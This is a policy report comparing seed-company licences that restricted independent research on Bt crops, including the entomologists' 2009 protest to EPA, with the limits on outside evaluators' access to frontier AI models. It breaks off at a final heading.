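# Independent research on patented crops and on frontier AI models: how access was restricted, contested and granted

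## What independent testing requires, for seeds and for AI models

Independent product testing is done by people who neither make nor sell the product. It is simplest when testers can buy the product and do as they please with it. That has been difficult with genetically engineered seed and with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. From the late 1990s, American companies sold the seed under licences that forbade buyers to do research on it. The industry agreed on broader terms for university research only after insect scientists protested in 2009. AI developers now decide, in a partly similar way, which outsiders may study their most capable models and how closely. The comparison is this report's own.

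### Bt crops and the insects that adapt to them

*Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, is a soil bacterium that makes proteins poisonous to particular insects. A Bt crop carries the bacterium's gene for one of these proteins, so the plant makes its own insecticide. The first Bt corn protected against the European corn borer, a moth whose caterpillars tunnel into the stalk. Varieties against the corn rootworm, a beetle whose larvae eat the roots, followed in 2003. According to USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States*, Bt corn covered about 8 percent of the country's corn acres in 1997 and 87 percent in 2025. USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025* (2026) puts the 2026 corn crop at 95.3 million acres.

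Insects can evolve resistance to Bt as they can to most pesticides. If a few insects in a field carry a gene that lets them survive the toxin, they are the ones left to breed, and the gene becomes more common in the next generation. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) guide *Insect Resistance Management for Bt Plant-Incorporated Protectants* lists three features of Bt crops that can speed this up. The plants make the toxin at high levels in most or all of their tissues, they make it all season, and some of the main pests eat almost nothing but corn or cotton, so few of those insects escape exposure.

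The main countermeasure is the refuge, a planting of non-Bt plants in or near the Bt field. Insects in the refuge are not exposed to the toxin, so resistance gives them no advantage and many susceptible insects survive. If ten resistant moths survive in the Bt field while a thousand susceptible ones emerge in the refuge, nearly every resistant moth will mate with a susceptible one. Their offspring will inherit one copy of the resistance gene instead of two. If one copy is not enough to protect them, the Bt plants will kill those offspring too. This slows resistance but does not rule it out, and EPA's stated goal is to delay it.

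The required size and distance of a refuge depend on the pest's biology. For corn with a single toxin against moths, EPA requires a refuge of 20 percent in the Corn Belt and 50 percent in cotton-growing regions, where the corn earworm feeds on both crops and can encounter Bt toxins in each. These figures fall to 5 and 20 percent for "pyramids", varieties with two or more toxins aimed at the same pest. A moth refuge may be up to half a mile away, but a rootworm refuge must be beside the Bt field or inside it. Some products mix the refuge seed into the bag to ensure that farmers plant it. Each of these numbers is based on field measurements of insects, and farmers could lose the technology if a measurement is wrong.

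EPA has authority here because it treats the toxin as a pesticide. EPA's *Overview of Plant Incorporated Protectants* explains that the agency regulates the protein and its gene but not the plant. Before selling the pesticide, a company must register it with data showing that it poses no unreasonable risk to health or the environment. EPA also requires a plan for managing resistance. Companies do much of the later checking themselves. They sample pest populations every year, investigate reports of unexpected damage, visit farms to see whether growers planted their refuges, and report to EPA. An outsider who wants the full reports has to file a freedom-of-information request, which includes a check that the requester does not represent a multinational pesticide producer.

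EPA gets outside scientific advice from its Scientific Advisory Panel, which Congress created in 1975. The head of EPA appoints the panel's seven permanent members from nominees of the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, and about 60 other scientists are available to join particular reviews, according to EPA's *FIFRA Scientific Advisory Panel (SAP) Basic Information*. The panel advises on the science and leaves policy to the agency. Under its charter, EPA's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act Scientific Advisory Panel* (2026), meetings are normally open and the public may comment. Panels in 1998 and 2000 helped make refuges a core part of the strategy.

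The panel reviews evidence but does not run field trials, so its advice can be no better than the studies others have been able to do. It also needs members without a stake in the outcome. EPA (2026) asks candidates to disclose their finances, including any sources of research support. Sappington, Ostlie and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Conducting public-sector research on commercialized transgenic seed* that this kind of screening had kept many of the most experienced people in their own field off the panels. Scientists had to sign agreements with seed companies before they could study the seed, and EPA saw those agreements as ties to industry.

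### Who tests seed for farmers

Most of the scientists discussed here work for land-grant universities, the public colleges that grew out of federal laws of 1862 and 1890. Besides teaching and doing research, these universities must bring research to people who are not enrolled, a duty called extension. USDA NIFA, the federal agency that oversees this work, counts more than 100 land-grant institutions, with extension offices in or near almost all of the country's 3,000 counties. The duty comes from a 1914 law, which Mississippi State University Extension reproduces in *Smith-Lever Act*. The law provides for spreading "useful and practical information" on agriculture and for demonstrations of existing or improved technologies.

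This includes testing the products companies sell. *2024 Iowa Evaluation of Insecticides and Plant-Incorporated Protectants* (Gassmann and Brenizer, 2025) reports one such programme at Iowa State University. At one farm, researchers planted corn with three different packages of rootworm protection beside corn with none. In July they dug up roots and scored the damage from 0 to 3, by the number of rings of roots that larvae had eaten. The unprotected corn averaged 0.42. All the protected hybrids averaged less than 0.1, and the packages did not differ significantly from one another, although one combined all the rootworm defences from the other two. Rootworm pressure in that field was light, so differences might appear in a worse year. Still, farmers deciding what to plant can use this result, and seed companies have little reason to publish it.

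Extension staff also compile information across companies. Michigan State University's *Handy Bt Trait Table*, which entomologists at Michigan State and Texas A&M update every year, lists the trait packages on the market and the insect species in which resistance has appeared.

Sappington and colleagues, several of whom did this kind of work, wrote that public researchers had previously been free to buy any seed, pesticide or machine on the market and test it without asking the maker. The licence on engineered seed ended that freedom. They argued that public research is credible only if scientists are free to frame the questions, design the experiments, follow unexpected leads and share what they find.

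### Frontier models and how outsiders reach them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its core is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, inspect its workings and alter it by training it further.

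Many companies keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Outsiders use these models through a chat application or an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send inputs to the company's servers and receive the model's outputs. Other developers publish weights for anyone to download. Like an entomologist with a bag of seed, a researcher with a downloaded copy has the thing itself, though a licence may forbid some uses of it. Some companies also run programmes in which they invite chosen evaluators to test a model, often before its release.

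These routes differ a good deal in what they allow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this approach. The safeguards on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and usage caps can stop a tester from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result. Invited evaluators may avoid some of these limits, but they tend to get days when they could use weeks. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

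Terms of service, the contract a user accepts when opening an account, typically list forbidden uses and allow the company to suspend anyone who breaks the rules. Researchers testing a model's safeguards often have to attempt what the rules forbid, such as coaxing the model into giving dangerous instructions. The company may not be able to tell a careful safety test from a real attempt at misuse.

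Restrictions on testing AI models resemble seed licences, but AI companies have more control over access. Entomologists already had the seed, and only a contract kept them from experimenting on it. API users never hold the model itself, and the company can change it or cut off their access at any time. Sappington and colleagues acknowledged that seed companies had reason to fear that competitors might copy their technology and that campaigners might exploit poor studies. AI companies have similar worries about trade secrets, and they also worry about misuse. Evaluators sometimes work with a version of a model that will not refuse requests, and Charnock and colleagues note that a malicious evaluator could use it to help mount a cyberattack. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain such risks. Even so, some restrictions that were hard to defend for corn may be reasonable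 for a frontier model.

### Seven tests of independence

Whether research is independent depends on who holds several separate powers, even if nobody has used them lately. A company may give up some of these powers and keep others. Sappington and colleagues argued that once a seed company is able to influence the flow of data, and has done so in the past, readers have grounds to doubt any study of its crops, including the sound ones. Most of the seven questions below come from their complaints, and this report extends them to AI.

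1. **Who is admitted?** Under the seed licences, a public scientist could study a company's engineered corn only with that company's permission. Before an AI model's release, the developer usually picks who may test it.

2. **Who chooses the question?** A seed researcher who stumbled on something unexpected had to go back and ask permission again before following it up. AI developers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*, can substantially influence the scope and timing of any assessment that draws on non-public information.

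3. **What can be examined?** Attempts to measure how much Bt toxin a plant carries in different tissues, and at different ages, were among the studies most exposed to company restrictions. An AI evaluator with "black-box" access can read a model's answers but cannot look at the weights or the internal activity behind them.

4. **Can rival products be compared?** A trial of several companies' seed needed a separate agreement with each, and any of them could pull out if the results began to look bad. Anyone can put the same questions to competing AI models through public APIs, whereas access to the insides of closed models has to come from each company separately.

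5. **Who controls publication?** In some cases seed companies gave implicit approval to experiments and later blocked their publication because the results were unflattering, as the editors of Scientific American wrote in *Do Seed Companies Control GM Crop Research?* AI developers can influence publication as well when an assessment uses non-public information.

6. **Can access be withdrawn?** Ken Ostlie, an entomologist at the University of Minnesota, told the New York Times for *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research* (2009) that a study of corn and rootworms had to stop after the seed company Syngenta withdrew its permission. An AI company can close a researcher's account, or retire the model under study so that nobody outside can repeat the experiment.

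7. **Who pays?** The Iowa State trials had support from AMVAC, BASF and Bayer, all of which sell products for protecting corn. For AI, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) takes up the same problem under the heading of separating who pays from who evaluates.

The answers can differ even within one ordinary university seed trial. Under the contract in the Texas A&M Crop Testing Program's *2026 Corn Performance Trials*, a seed company chooses which hybrids to enter and pays $275 for each one at each location. Iowa State University's *ICPT Corn* sets a fee of $600 per entry. Industry funding looks bad on the seventh test, but the Texas fee is fixed in advance and does not depend on how a hybrid performs. The university plants the entries in random order, repeats each one four times at every site, owns all the data and may publish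 it. A company whose hybrid does badly has no contractual way to suppress the result, and the hybrid appears in the same trial as its competitors'.

The same contract allows the university to use the seed for the performance trial "and for no other research purpose". A scientist who noticed odd insect damage in one of those plots could record it, but could not study the leftover seed in a laboratory to find out why.

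## How seed licences came to forbid research, 1980 to 2008

For most of American history nobody could patent a plant, because patents were for inventions and plants were generally seen as products of nature. Congress made a first exception in 1930 for plants that breeders copy by grafting or from cuttings, according to *J.E.M. Ag Supply, Inc. v. Pioneer Hi-Bred International, Inc* (Roberts, 2003), a law review article named after the court case it explains. Congress deliberately excluded plants grown from seed, such as corn, cotton and soybeans.

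Breeders of those crops got a weaker kind of protection in 1970, under the Plant Variety Protection Act. If a variety is new, distinct, uniform and stable, its breeder can get a certificate that stops others from selling or reproducing it for twenty years. Farmers may still save and replant seed from their own harvest. The U.S. Code also exempts use of the variety for "plant breeding or other bona fide research". A scientist who bought the seed could test it against other varieties and breed new ones from it.

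### From an oil-eating bacterium to corn

Utility patents, the ordinary patents that cover machines and drugs, are harder to get and much stronger. The owner can stop others from making, using or selling the invention for twenty years from the application date, and Congress never added a general exception for research.

In 1980 the Supreme Court extended these patents to living things. It ruled five to four in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that a scientist could patent a bacterium engineered to break down components of crude oil, because the organism was a product of human ingenuity. Five years later the Patent Office's appeals board applied the same reasoning to corn in *Ex parte Hibberd*. The office then granted utility patents on seed-grown plants for sixteen years without a Supreme Court ruling on whether it could. By 2001, Roberts reports, there were more than 1,800 patents on seeds and plants,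 including some on corn that makes Bt toxins.

The test case involved J.E.M. Ag Supply, a small farm-supply business in Belmond, Iowa, that traded as Farm Advantage. In 1998 it bought 600 bags of hybrid corn seed made by Pioneer Hi-Bred and resold them to farmers without Pioneer's permission. Pioneer sued, citing seventeen patents. Farm Advantage argued that the patents were void because Congress had meant the 1970 act to be the only protection for plants grown from seed.

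In December 2001 the Supreme Court sided with Pioneer, six to two. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that nothing in the 1970 act made it the only way to protect these plants. He reasoned that the two systems could coexist because a utility patent is harder to obtain and gives stronger protection. The majority also gave weight to the fact that Congress had let the Patent Office grant utility patents on plants since 1985. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought Congress had passed the plant statutes to keep these plants out of the general patent law.

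The ruling confirmed that a seed company could choose the form of protection that had no research exemption, although nobody in the case was arguing about research.

### "Idle curiosity"

American judges had recognised a defence of "experimental use" for people who use a patented invention without permission. In 2002, a dispute over lasers made it clearer how much this defence protected a university. Madey, a professor who owned patents on laser equipment, had moved a laboratory from Stanford to Duke University. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director and kept using the equipment, and he sued. Duke answered that it was doing academic research.

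In *Madey v. Duke* (2002), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, rejected Duke University's broad version of the experimental-use defence. The court held that the defence covers only acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry". It does not cover acts that further the "legitimate business" of the person or institution, even if they are not for profit. A university's business includes educating students and attracting grants, so even research with no commercial use could infringe. The court sent the case back to the lower court to apply this narrower test.

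By that standard, an extension entomologist who tested rootworm corn would have had a weak defence, because telling farmers how well a product works is part of a land-grant university's legitimate business and is not done for amusement.

Janis (2003), in *Experimental Use and the Shape of Patent Rights for Plant Innovation*, argued that *Madey* changed less than some lawyers supposed when they called it a break with two centuries of precedent. American courts had always described the experimental use defence as narrow and had almost never applied it. Janis also pointed out that Duke is private, whereas state universities may be immune from patent suits under the Eleventh Amendment, which limits lawsuits against states in federal court. Patent owners had seldom sued academic researchers. Janis suggested that the damages were often too small to justify a lawsuit, and that both patent owners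 and universities may have feared setting an unfavourable precedent.

Janis thought it would be a mistake for a court to borrow the 1970 act's research exemption for patent law. The act requires less of breeders than patents do and gives them weaker rights, and its exemptions are part of that bargain. The Federal Circuit had already refused to carry the act's seed-saving exemption into patent law.

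The different kinds of protection still overlap. Brownell's *The Perils of Overprotecting Genetically Modified Plants* (2026) lists restrictions on independent research among the resulting harms, but its proposed remedies (stricter patent standards, compulsory licences and wider rights to save seed) do not include a research exemption.

In the early 2000s, a scientist at a state university who bought engineered seed and experimented on it might have infringed a patent, but might also have been safe from a lawsuit over it. Seed companies could also rely on a contract.

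### What the buyer agreed to

The tag on Pioneer's seed bags in 1998, as Roberts quotes it, licensed the buyer "to produce a single corn crop". It prohibited using the seed for propagation or to develop another variety, but did not mention research by name. Explicit bans on research appeared at about this time. In 2009 the editors of Scientific American wrote that the agreements of Monsanto, Pioneer and Syngenta had forbidden independent research for a decade. If so, the bans began before the Supreme Court confirmed the patents.

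Growers who signed Monsanto's agreement of about 2005 promised not to use the seed, or let others use it, for "crop breeding, research, generation of herbicide registration data, or Seed production". They also promised to plant it for only one commercial crop and not to supply it to anyone else for planting.

A contract was a much simpler tool than a patent. The 2007 Monsanto agreement reprinted in *Farmers' Guide to GM Contracts* lists eighteen patents for one corn product, MON88017. To win a patent case, a company has to show that the scientist's work infringed at least one valid patent, and a state university can plead immunity. In a contract case, the company has to show that the buyer promised not to do research and then did it. People can generally sign away freedoms the law gives them, so even an exemption as broad as the one in the 1970 act might not have protected a scientist who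 had signed.

State law governed the contract, and Monsanto (2012) specified the laws of Missouri and the United States. It is less certain whether a court would have enforced a research ban against a public university, but a company could also refuse to supply seed the next year, which was a serious threat to someone who worked only on corn insects.

The words "or let others" also restricted scientists who had signed nothing. Chris DiFonzo, an entomologist at Michigan State University, said in the New York Times article *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research* that she kept out of fields of engineered crops when she surveyed insects, because her presence would have put the farmer in breach. By 2008 more than half of American corn made a Bt toxin. A survey that skipped those fields missed the places where insects were most likely to develop resistance.

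### Asking permission

Companies allowed a good deal of research, but scientists had to ask permission. According to Sappington and colleagues, the university and the company then usually negotiated an agreement for that one study. The university wanted to protect its scientists' right to publish, while the company wanted a say in how the scientists designed the research and reported the results. These talks were expensive and slow. Midwestern farmers plant corn once a year, so a scientist whose contract arrived a few weeks late could miss a whole season.

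Even with a signed agreement, scientists could not be sure that the company would let them run a trial to harvest, finish a study lasting several years, or publish their results. Many therefore never started, and universities often would not allow an important experiment to begin without a guarantee against interruption. Researchers also hesitated to include such work in federal grant applications because they could not promise to carry it out. The amount of research lost this way is impossible to measure, because there is no record of refusal for studies that nobody proposed.

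Some universities did not have to negotiate case by case. Monsanto said its broader research licences with universities went back years, according to the journalist Bruce Stutz's article *Companies put restrictions on research into GM crops* (Resilience, 2010). Sappington and colleagues confirmed that a few such agreements existed, but wrote that they were not widely known or used.

Confidentiality terms could also limit what extension specialists told farmers. Larry Bledsoe, an extension entomologist at Purdue University, described having to tell Indiana farmers that he could not answer their question because of an agreement with a company. "There is silence and blinks from the farmer audience," Bledsoe said in an article excerpted in *Letting science do its job*, a post by GMWatch, which campaigns against engineered crops.

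Studies comparing several companies' seed were the easiest to block, because every company had to agree. Suppose a scientist wants to test corn from four companies side by side, and each company has an 80 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others. The chance that all four agree is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If the trial needs a second season and each company decides again with the same odds, the chance of completing it falls to about 17 percent. For the one-year trial to have a 90 percent chance, each company would have to be about 97 percent likely to agree.

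The 80 percent figure is hypothetical, and real companies would not decide independently. If they tended to agree or refuse together, the chance that all of them agreed would be higher than 41 percent, though never above 80. The larger problem is that a company that expects its product to do badly has the most reason to refuse, so the comparisons that went ahead would tend to lack the weakest products.

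### The hardest things to study

In the experience of Sappington and colleagues, one of the topics that ran into trouble more than others was how much toxin a plant's different tissues contain as it ages. The refuge strategy depends on this dose. If the toxin is weaker in some tissues, or fades late in the season, more insects with one copy of a resistance gene survive, and the refuge may need to be larger. An outside scientist who wanted to check the dose needed consent from the company whose refuge requirement might increase as a result.

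Effects on other species were also difficult to study, including effects on insects that eat pests, small organisms that break down dead plants, and life in streams near the fields. Research was also difficult on secondary pests, which damage the crop but are not the toxin's intended targets. Charles Benbrook, a former director of the National Academy of Sciences' agriculture board, told Resilience that companies had also disapproved of work on plant diseases and on weeds evolving resistance to herbicides.

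Having to ask permission again before following up an unexpected result is especially harmful to research on resistance. The first sign of resistance is often something like a patch of badly chewed roots in a field that should be protected, and researchers need to be free to find out what caused it.

### Studies that stopped, and one that nobody published

In 2007, three companies agreed to let Ken Ostlie compare their corn in a Minnesota rootworm study. Syngenta ended the study by withdrawing a year later. Ostlie told the New York Times that the company withdrew because it had decided that continuing was "not in its best interest". Syngenta's standard agreement with growers went beyond a general ban on research by specifically forbidding buyers to compare its seed with a rival's.

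Mark Boetel, an entomologist at North Dakota State University, wanted to study how engineered sugar beets would respond to an insecticide treatment before the seed first went on sale in 2008. He never planted the trial because the university could not agree with Monsanto and Syngenta on publication and intellectual property. Farmers were therefore able to buy the seed before he had an answer to give them.

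A more serious allegation concerns lady beetles, which farmers value because they eat pests. Emily Waltz reported it in *Nature Biotechnology* in 2009, and the Non-GMO Report's *Journal article says suppressed study found GM corn killed ladybugs* summarises her account. In 2001 Pioneer had developed a corn containing a pair of Bt proteins, Cry34Ab1 and Cry35Ab1, that kill rootworms. It asked university laboratories to check for unintended effects on lady beetles. The scientists fed the corn to the beetles, and nearly all died after the eighth day of their life cycle. One of the scientists, speaking anonymously, said Pioneer then forbade the group to make the data public in any way. Pioneer gave the EPA its own data, which showed no harm to lady beetles, and in 2003 won approval to sell a corn with these proteins.

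A Pioneer scientist replied that the corn on sale contained a different genetic construct from the one that had killed the beetles. That may well be true, and would be a good reason not to apply the early result to the commercial product. The anonymous scientist said that the EPA knew of the university data and did nothing, and that Pioneer's own data were flawed. Because the experiment was unpublished, other scientists could not judge between these accounts or try to repeat the result. The case is therefore weak evidence that the corn on sale harmed lady beetles. If the anonymous scientist's account is accurate, the case strongly suggests that a company could keep an unwelcome finding out of the literature.

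Elson Shields, an entomologist at Cornell University, thought selective permission was worse than a blanket refusal. In a letter to an EPA official quoted in Scientific American, he wrote that companies decided partly by how "friendly" or "hostile" they believed a scientist to be. He told the New York Times that people were afraid of being blacklisted. Benbrook said that scientists whose data challenged the companies had faced "personal and professional threats", though he was by then chief scientist of The Organic Center and gave no names. These individual accounts do not show how often companies refused permission. But if Shields was right about how companies chose, even a high approval rate would not be reassuring, because the approved studies would come disproportionately from scientists the companies considered friendly.

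### The companies' reasons

The companies had real reasons to restrict how their seed was used, most obviously to prevent copying. A new crop line takes years and a great deal of money to develop, and once it is stable a competitor with a few plants can multiply it into thousands. But Monsanto's clause listed "crop breeding" and "research" separately, so the company could have dropped the ban on research and kept the ban on breeding. Its patents would still have prevented rivals from selling copies. Counting dead beetles or scoring root damage does not help anyone copy a gene. Sappington and colleagues accepted secrecy for products still in development, as they had for years with pesticides, but objected to extending it to seed already on sale.

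Companies also cited their duties to regulators. William Niebur, who ran crop research at DuPont, Pioneer's owner, said that the company needed "very strict control measures" to protect its relationship with government agencies. But Dale Kemery, an EPA spokesman, said that the government required only that companies manage insect resistance, and that any other restriction in the contracts was the companies' own choice.

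The worry about poor studies deserves more sympathy, because a badly designed trial can make a good product look bad and a correction rarely gets the same attention. The problem is that the company screens the studies of its own seed. Guillemaud, Lombaert and Bourguet (2016), in *Conflicts of Interest in GM Bt Crop Efficacy and Durability Studies*, examined 672 research articles on how well Bt crops work and how long they keep working. Forty percent of the articles had a conflict of interest involving the industry, and those articles reached conclusions favourable to the companies 50 percent more often than the rest. If 40 in every 100 articles without a conflict were favourable, for example, about 60 in every 100 with one would be. This does not prove that industry ties change results, since companies may prefer to work with scientists who study their better products. Still, it gives little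 reason to trust companies with the screening.

The companies also feared that opponents of engineered crops would exploit any bad news. Opponents did campaign against the crops, but the entomologists who complained were not among them. They wanted to tell farmers how to use the technology well, and a finding that Bt corn worked would have carried more weight coming from them than from Monsanto. Benbrook argued that without independent voices the public had only company publicity and activists' spin.

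Another motive fits the ban on comparisons better than any of these. Sappington and colleagues wrote that companies wanted to maintain the "perceived relative value" of their products against those of competitors. That is an understandable commercial aim, but the ban made it harder for farmers to find out the products' actual relative value, which they need to know when choosing seed.

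## The entomologists' protest of 2009

Public scientists who study the corn rootworm belong to a research committee known by its project number, NCCC-46. It held its 2009 annual meeting in Minneapolis on 26 and 27 January, according to *Meeting Authorization*, a notice in NIMSS, a database of joint research by state universities. Entomologists asked seed company representatives to ease the research ban, probably at this meeting. The journalist Jim Ruen, in trade magazine articles that GMWatch reposted, says only that they asked at a regional research meeting that January. The representatives replied that the restrictions would stay, for legal reasons. In February the scientists took their complaint to the EPA.

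### Two statements in two dockets

EPA's Scientific Advisory Panel had two meetings planned for the last week of February, each with its own docket, a public file to which anyone could submit comments. The first meeting (docket EPA-HQ-OPP-2008-0836) was about a new Pioneer corn called Optimum AcreMax 1, according to the agenda in EPA's *Scientific Issues Associated with Evaluation of the Resistance Risks* (2009). The second (docket 0835) was about the data companies must submit to register any Bt crop, according to EPA's *Scientific Issues Associated with the Data Required to Register Plant-Incorporated Protectants* (2009).

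The scientists sent a statement to each docket, so published accounts differ on how many of them there were. The New York Times reported the statement in docket 0836, which 26 scientists from 16 states signed. Sappington and colleagues reprinted the one in docket 0835, which 24 scientists from 17 states signed. Most of the signers were presumably the same people, but at least one must have signed only the shorter list, because it covered more states than the longer one. At least 27 scientists therefore took part.

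The two texts are almost identical. Both say that because of the licences "no truly independent research can be legally conducted on many critical questions", including how well the crops perform and how to manage resistance. Both warn that the panels were therefore getting too little data from public scientists. The signers added that they did not speak for the whole committee.

In the docket 0835 statement, the entomologists urged EPA to "require registrants to remove the prohibition on research on their products" and to make these registrants, the seed companies, expressly allow research by public-sector scientists. Published copies of the other statement stop just before this sentence.

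EPA already had some influence over these contracts. Eric Sachs of Monsanto told Ruen that EPA required signed statements from growers because of concerns about stewardship, meaning the proper use of the crops. The scientists were asking EPA to have the companies remove one clause and add a permission. That would have done much to meet most of the seven tests of independence, because if researchers did not need a company's consent, the company could not choose who did the research, narrow the question or pull out of a comparison halfway through.

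The scientists' demand covered only products already on sale, according to Elson Shields of Cornell, who became the group's spokesman. It would not have stopped Pioneer from blocking publication in the lady beetle case, which the agreement allowed because the corn was still in development. But Pioneer also refused to let the university researchers repeat the experiment once the crop was on the market, according to Emily Waltz's *Nature Biotechnology* article, reprinted in GMWatch's *New freedom to research GM seeds?* (2010). The proposal would have prevented that second refusal.

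### The refuge that Pioneer wanted to shrink

The first panel was about to consider a proposal from Pioneer that outside research could have helped to evaluate. The refuge for rootworm corn was then 20 percent of the field. EPA's *Optimum AcreMax Bt Corn Seed Blends* records that Pioneer proposed to cut it to between 2 and 5 percent and to mix the refuge seed into the bag with the rootworm corn seed.

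Christian Krupke, an entomologist at Purdue University, complained in *Crop Scientists Say Biotechnology Seed Companies Are Thwarting Research* that too few people had examined the plan's drawbacks because outsiders could not study it. William Niebur of DuPont, Pioneer's owner, answered that universities in Illinois, Iowa and Nebraska had helped to prepare the data. Both statements can be true, since those universities were working with the company.

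The panel liked the idea of mixing the seed but found "no compelling evidence" for the smaller refuge Pioneer wanted, according to Michigan State University's *Scientific advisory panel makes recommendations on optimum acre-max seed blend refuge*. Its members did not know, for example, how common resistance genes were among rootworms, or how many beetles with a single copy of such a gene would die on the corn. They advised keeping the refuge at 20 percent while researchers found out. The licences did not necessarily cause these gaps, since some of these things are hard to measure under any rules.

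### Why the signers withheld their names

The signers stated that nearly all of them "require cooperation from industry at some level" to do their research. Losing access to seed was a greater danger to them than losing company funding. Ken Ostlie of the University of Minnesota told Ruen that companies paid for only 5 to 7 percent of his research.

Young scientists had the most to lose, because they must publish to get tenure. *Biotech companies limiting independent GM analysis* (Fatka, 2009) reported that early-career researchers were advised not to sign. Ostlie said a company could shut down a scientist's research, which for junior faculty would be "career suicide".

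Anonymity made the complaint easier to dismiss, since readers could not ask the signers for examples. Shields told Ruen that nine of them came forward because they feared an anonymous letter would have little validity. (AI researchers who asked for similar protection in 2024 signed their open letter by name.) Krupke chaired the committee that drafted the statement but would not tell the New York Times whether he had signed it. A year later he co-wrote a paper with Sappington and seven others, and Resilience counts all nine among the 24 signers.

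Some of the entomologists spoke openly about how their research had been disrupted. Chris DiFonzo of Michigan State told Ruen that a study of Bt resistance she had worked on ended after someone threatened its leader with legal action. Another study, on insects that were not pests, was cut short because the rules did not let her give Bt pollen to a colleague. Ostlie told Fatka that Syngenta had withdrawn from his rootworm comparison two weeks after corn planting began, saying that it needed no more performance data. The company's spokesman later gave Waltz a different reason. He said Syngenta had decided in late 2007 to stay out of all comparisons, partly because its seed contained parts licensed from other companies under agreements not to compare products. If so, Syngenta could have told Ostlie months before planting.

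### Critics who liked the product

All the signers supported biotechnology, according to Fatka. Krupke said that they wanted Bt crops to remain effective in the long run, and that the vast majority of their dealings with the industry had been very positive. The companies' warnings about hostile activists therefore hardly applied to them.

The complaint also won unexpected allies. On a patent-law blog, Noonan (2009) compared the New York Times to a broken clock that is right twice a day and said the paper had "got it right on patenting" this time.

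Support from farmers probably worried the companies more, because farmers were their customers and wanted someone independent to check what they were buying. Minnesota's corn growers had helped pay for Ostlie's study because most research on engineered corn concerned the western corn rootworm, while they were having increasing trouble with the northern species. Their council was offended when Syngenta pulled out. Steve Sodeman, a Minnesota grower who sat on the National Corn Growers Association's biotechnology working group, told Ruen that he worried about paying $20 an acre for a trait only to see insects become resistant to it. Members of the association began raising the matter internally.

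### Experts whom EPA could not use

The scientists also objected that the licences limited who could advise EPA. Sappington and colleagues complained that the agreements needed to study engineered seed had given many experienced people a conflict of interest that disqualified them from the agency's panels. An entomologist could avoid the conflict by never working with engineered seed, but would then know much less about it.

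The licences therefore weakened the panels by limiting the public research that reached them and by removing people qualified to judge the companies' own data. Stricter screening, the usual remedy for conflicts of interest, would have removed more of those people. The scientists' solution was to remove the need for permission, so that a researcher could study a crop without having a tie to declare.

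The exclusion was not total. EPA's *Analysis of a Natural Refuge of Non-Cotton Hosts* (2006) lists Thomas Sappington as a member of a 2006 panel on Monsanto's cotton. EPA's *Insect Resistance Management for SmartStax Refuge-in-the-Bag* (2011) shows that his co-author Jon Tollefson served on a panel on engineered corn in December 2010. By then, the industry had changed its policy on research. "Many" is the scientists' own estimate, and they did not give a count.

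### The press and the companies' replies

The New York Times published its article on 20 February, three days before the first panel met. Without that article, the statements might have stayed in what Resilience calls "an obscure EPA docket". Farm papers covered the story in the spring, and Waltz's long article followed in October.

Later coverage reported more cases. Waltz wrote that the dispute that stopped Mark Boetel's sugar beet trial in North Dakota had also halted such research at the University of Minnesota, because Monsanto insisted on approving every publication. Bruce Tabashnik, an entomologist at the University of Arizona, had used a freedom-of-information request to get a company report about armyworms that had become resistant to a Bt corn in Puerto Rico. He told Waltz that an employee of Dow AgroSciences, one of the corn's makers, had threatened him with legal action if he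 cited the report.

In its August editorial, Scientific American told companies to drop the ban at once and called on EPA to make "unfettered access" for independent researchers a condition of approving new seeds. The entomologists had asked for less, seeking access only for public-sector scientists. The editors overstated their case when they wrote that only company-approved studies ever reached peer-reviewed journals. According to Ruen, Monsanto had by then given more than 150 institutions blanket permission, though it could withdraw that permission. Shields told Waltz that some scientists bought seed and broke the agreement. More than four years later, The NESS (2013), a sceptics' group, found people still sharing the editorial as if it were current.

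The companies' first replies were polite and conceded little. Monsanto's stewardship director, Rob Nixon, wrote in a statement posted by Biofortified that the company had enabled hundreds of independent studies and would use the comments to understand what researchers needed. Niebur said he would welcome a chance to talk. Sachs told Waltz that some scientists thought the issue had been "blown way out of proportion", and objected that the letter seemed to suggest that some crops on the market might be unsafe. The letter says that outsiders could not properly study performance, management, resistance and insect biology, but does not say that any crops might be unsafe.

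Sharyl Sauer, a spokesperson for Pioneer, said that the company turned down very few requests. That may be true, but the number of formal refusals was a poor measure of the problem. Shields told Ruen that companies rarely refused in writing. More often, he said, they refused orally or let their lawyers negotiate until planting time had passed. He also said that some colleagues changed their experiments to suit the companies, and requests for those altered experiments would count as approvals.

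Jerry Caulder, who had worked at Monsanto and founded the seed company Mycogen, told Ruen that when companies wrote these licences, nobody knew how easily a rival could get around the new plant patents. "We made things as restrictive as we could", he said, but they had not meant to prevent basic research.

### What EPA did

EPA did not impose the requirement that the scientists asked for. In December 2009 the companies were still refusing to remove the research ban from their bag tags, and they could not have refused an EPA order. EPA's spokesman said the companies had chosen these restrictions themselves, which may mean that EPA considered the clause not its concern.

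Some of the agency's advisers were more sympathetic. Several members of the first panel wrote that access for qualified researchers "must be more open and transparent", according to Michigan State University. They added that restricting public research on seed anyone could buy did "not reflect well on the biotech industry".

EPA continued work on the data rule that the second panel had discussed. EPA's October update, *Plant-Incorporated Protectant (PIP) Data Requirements Proposed Rule* (2009), describes plans to ask companies whether engineered genes could spread to other plants and whether the crops could become weeds. Such requirements can give EPA more data from companies, but they do not allow anyone else to collect data.

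### Why the industry changed its mind

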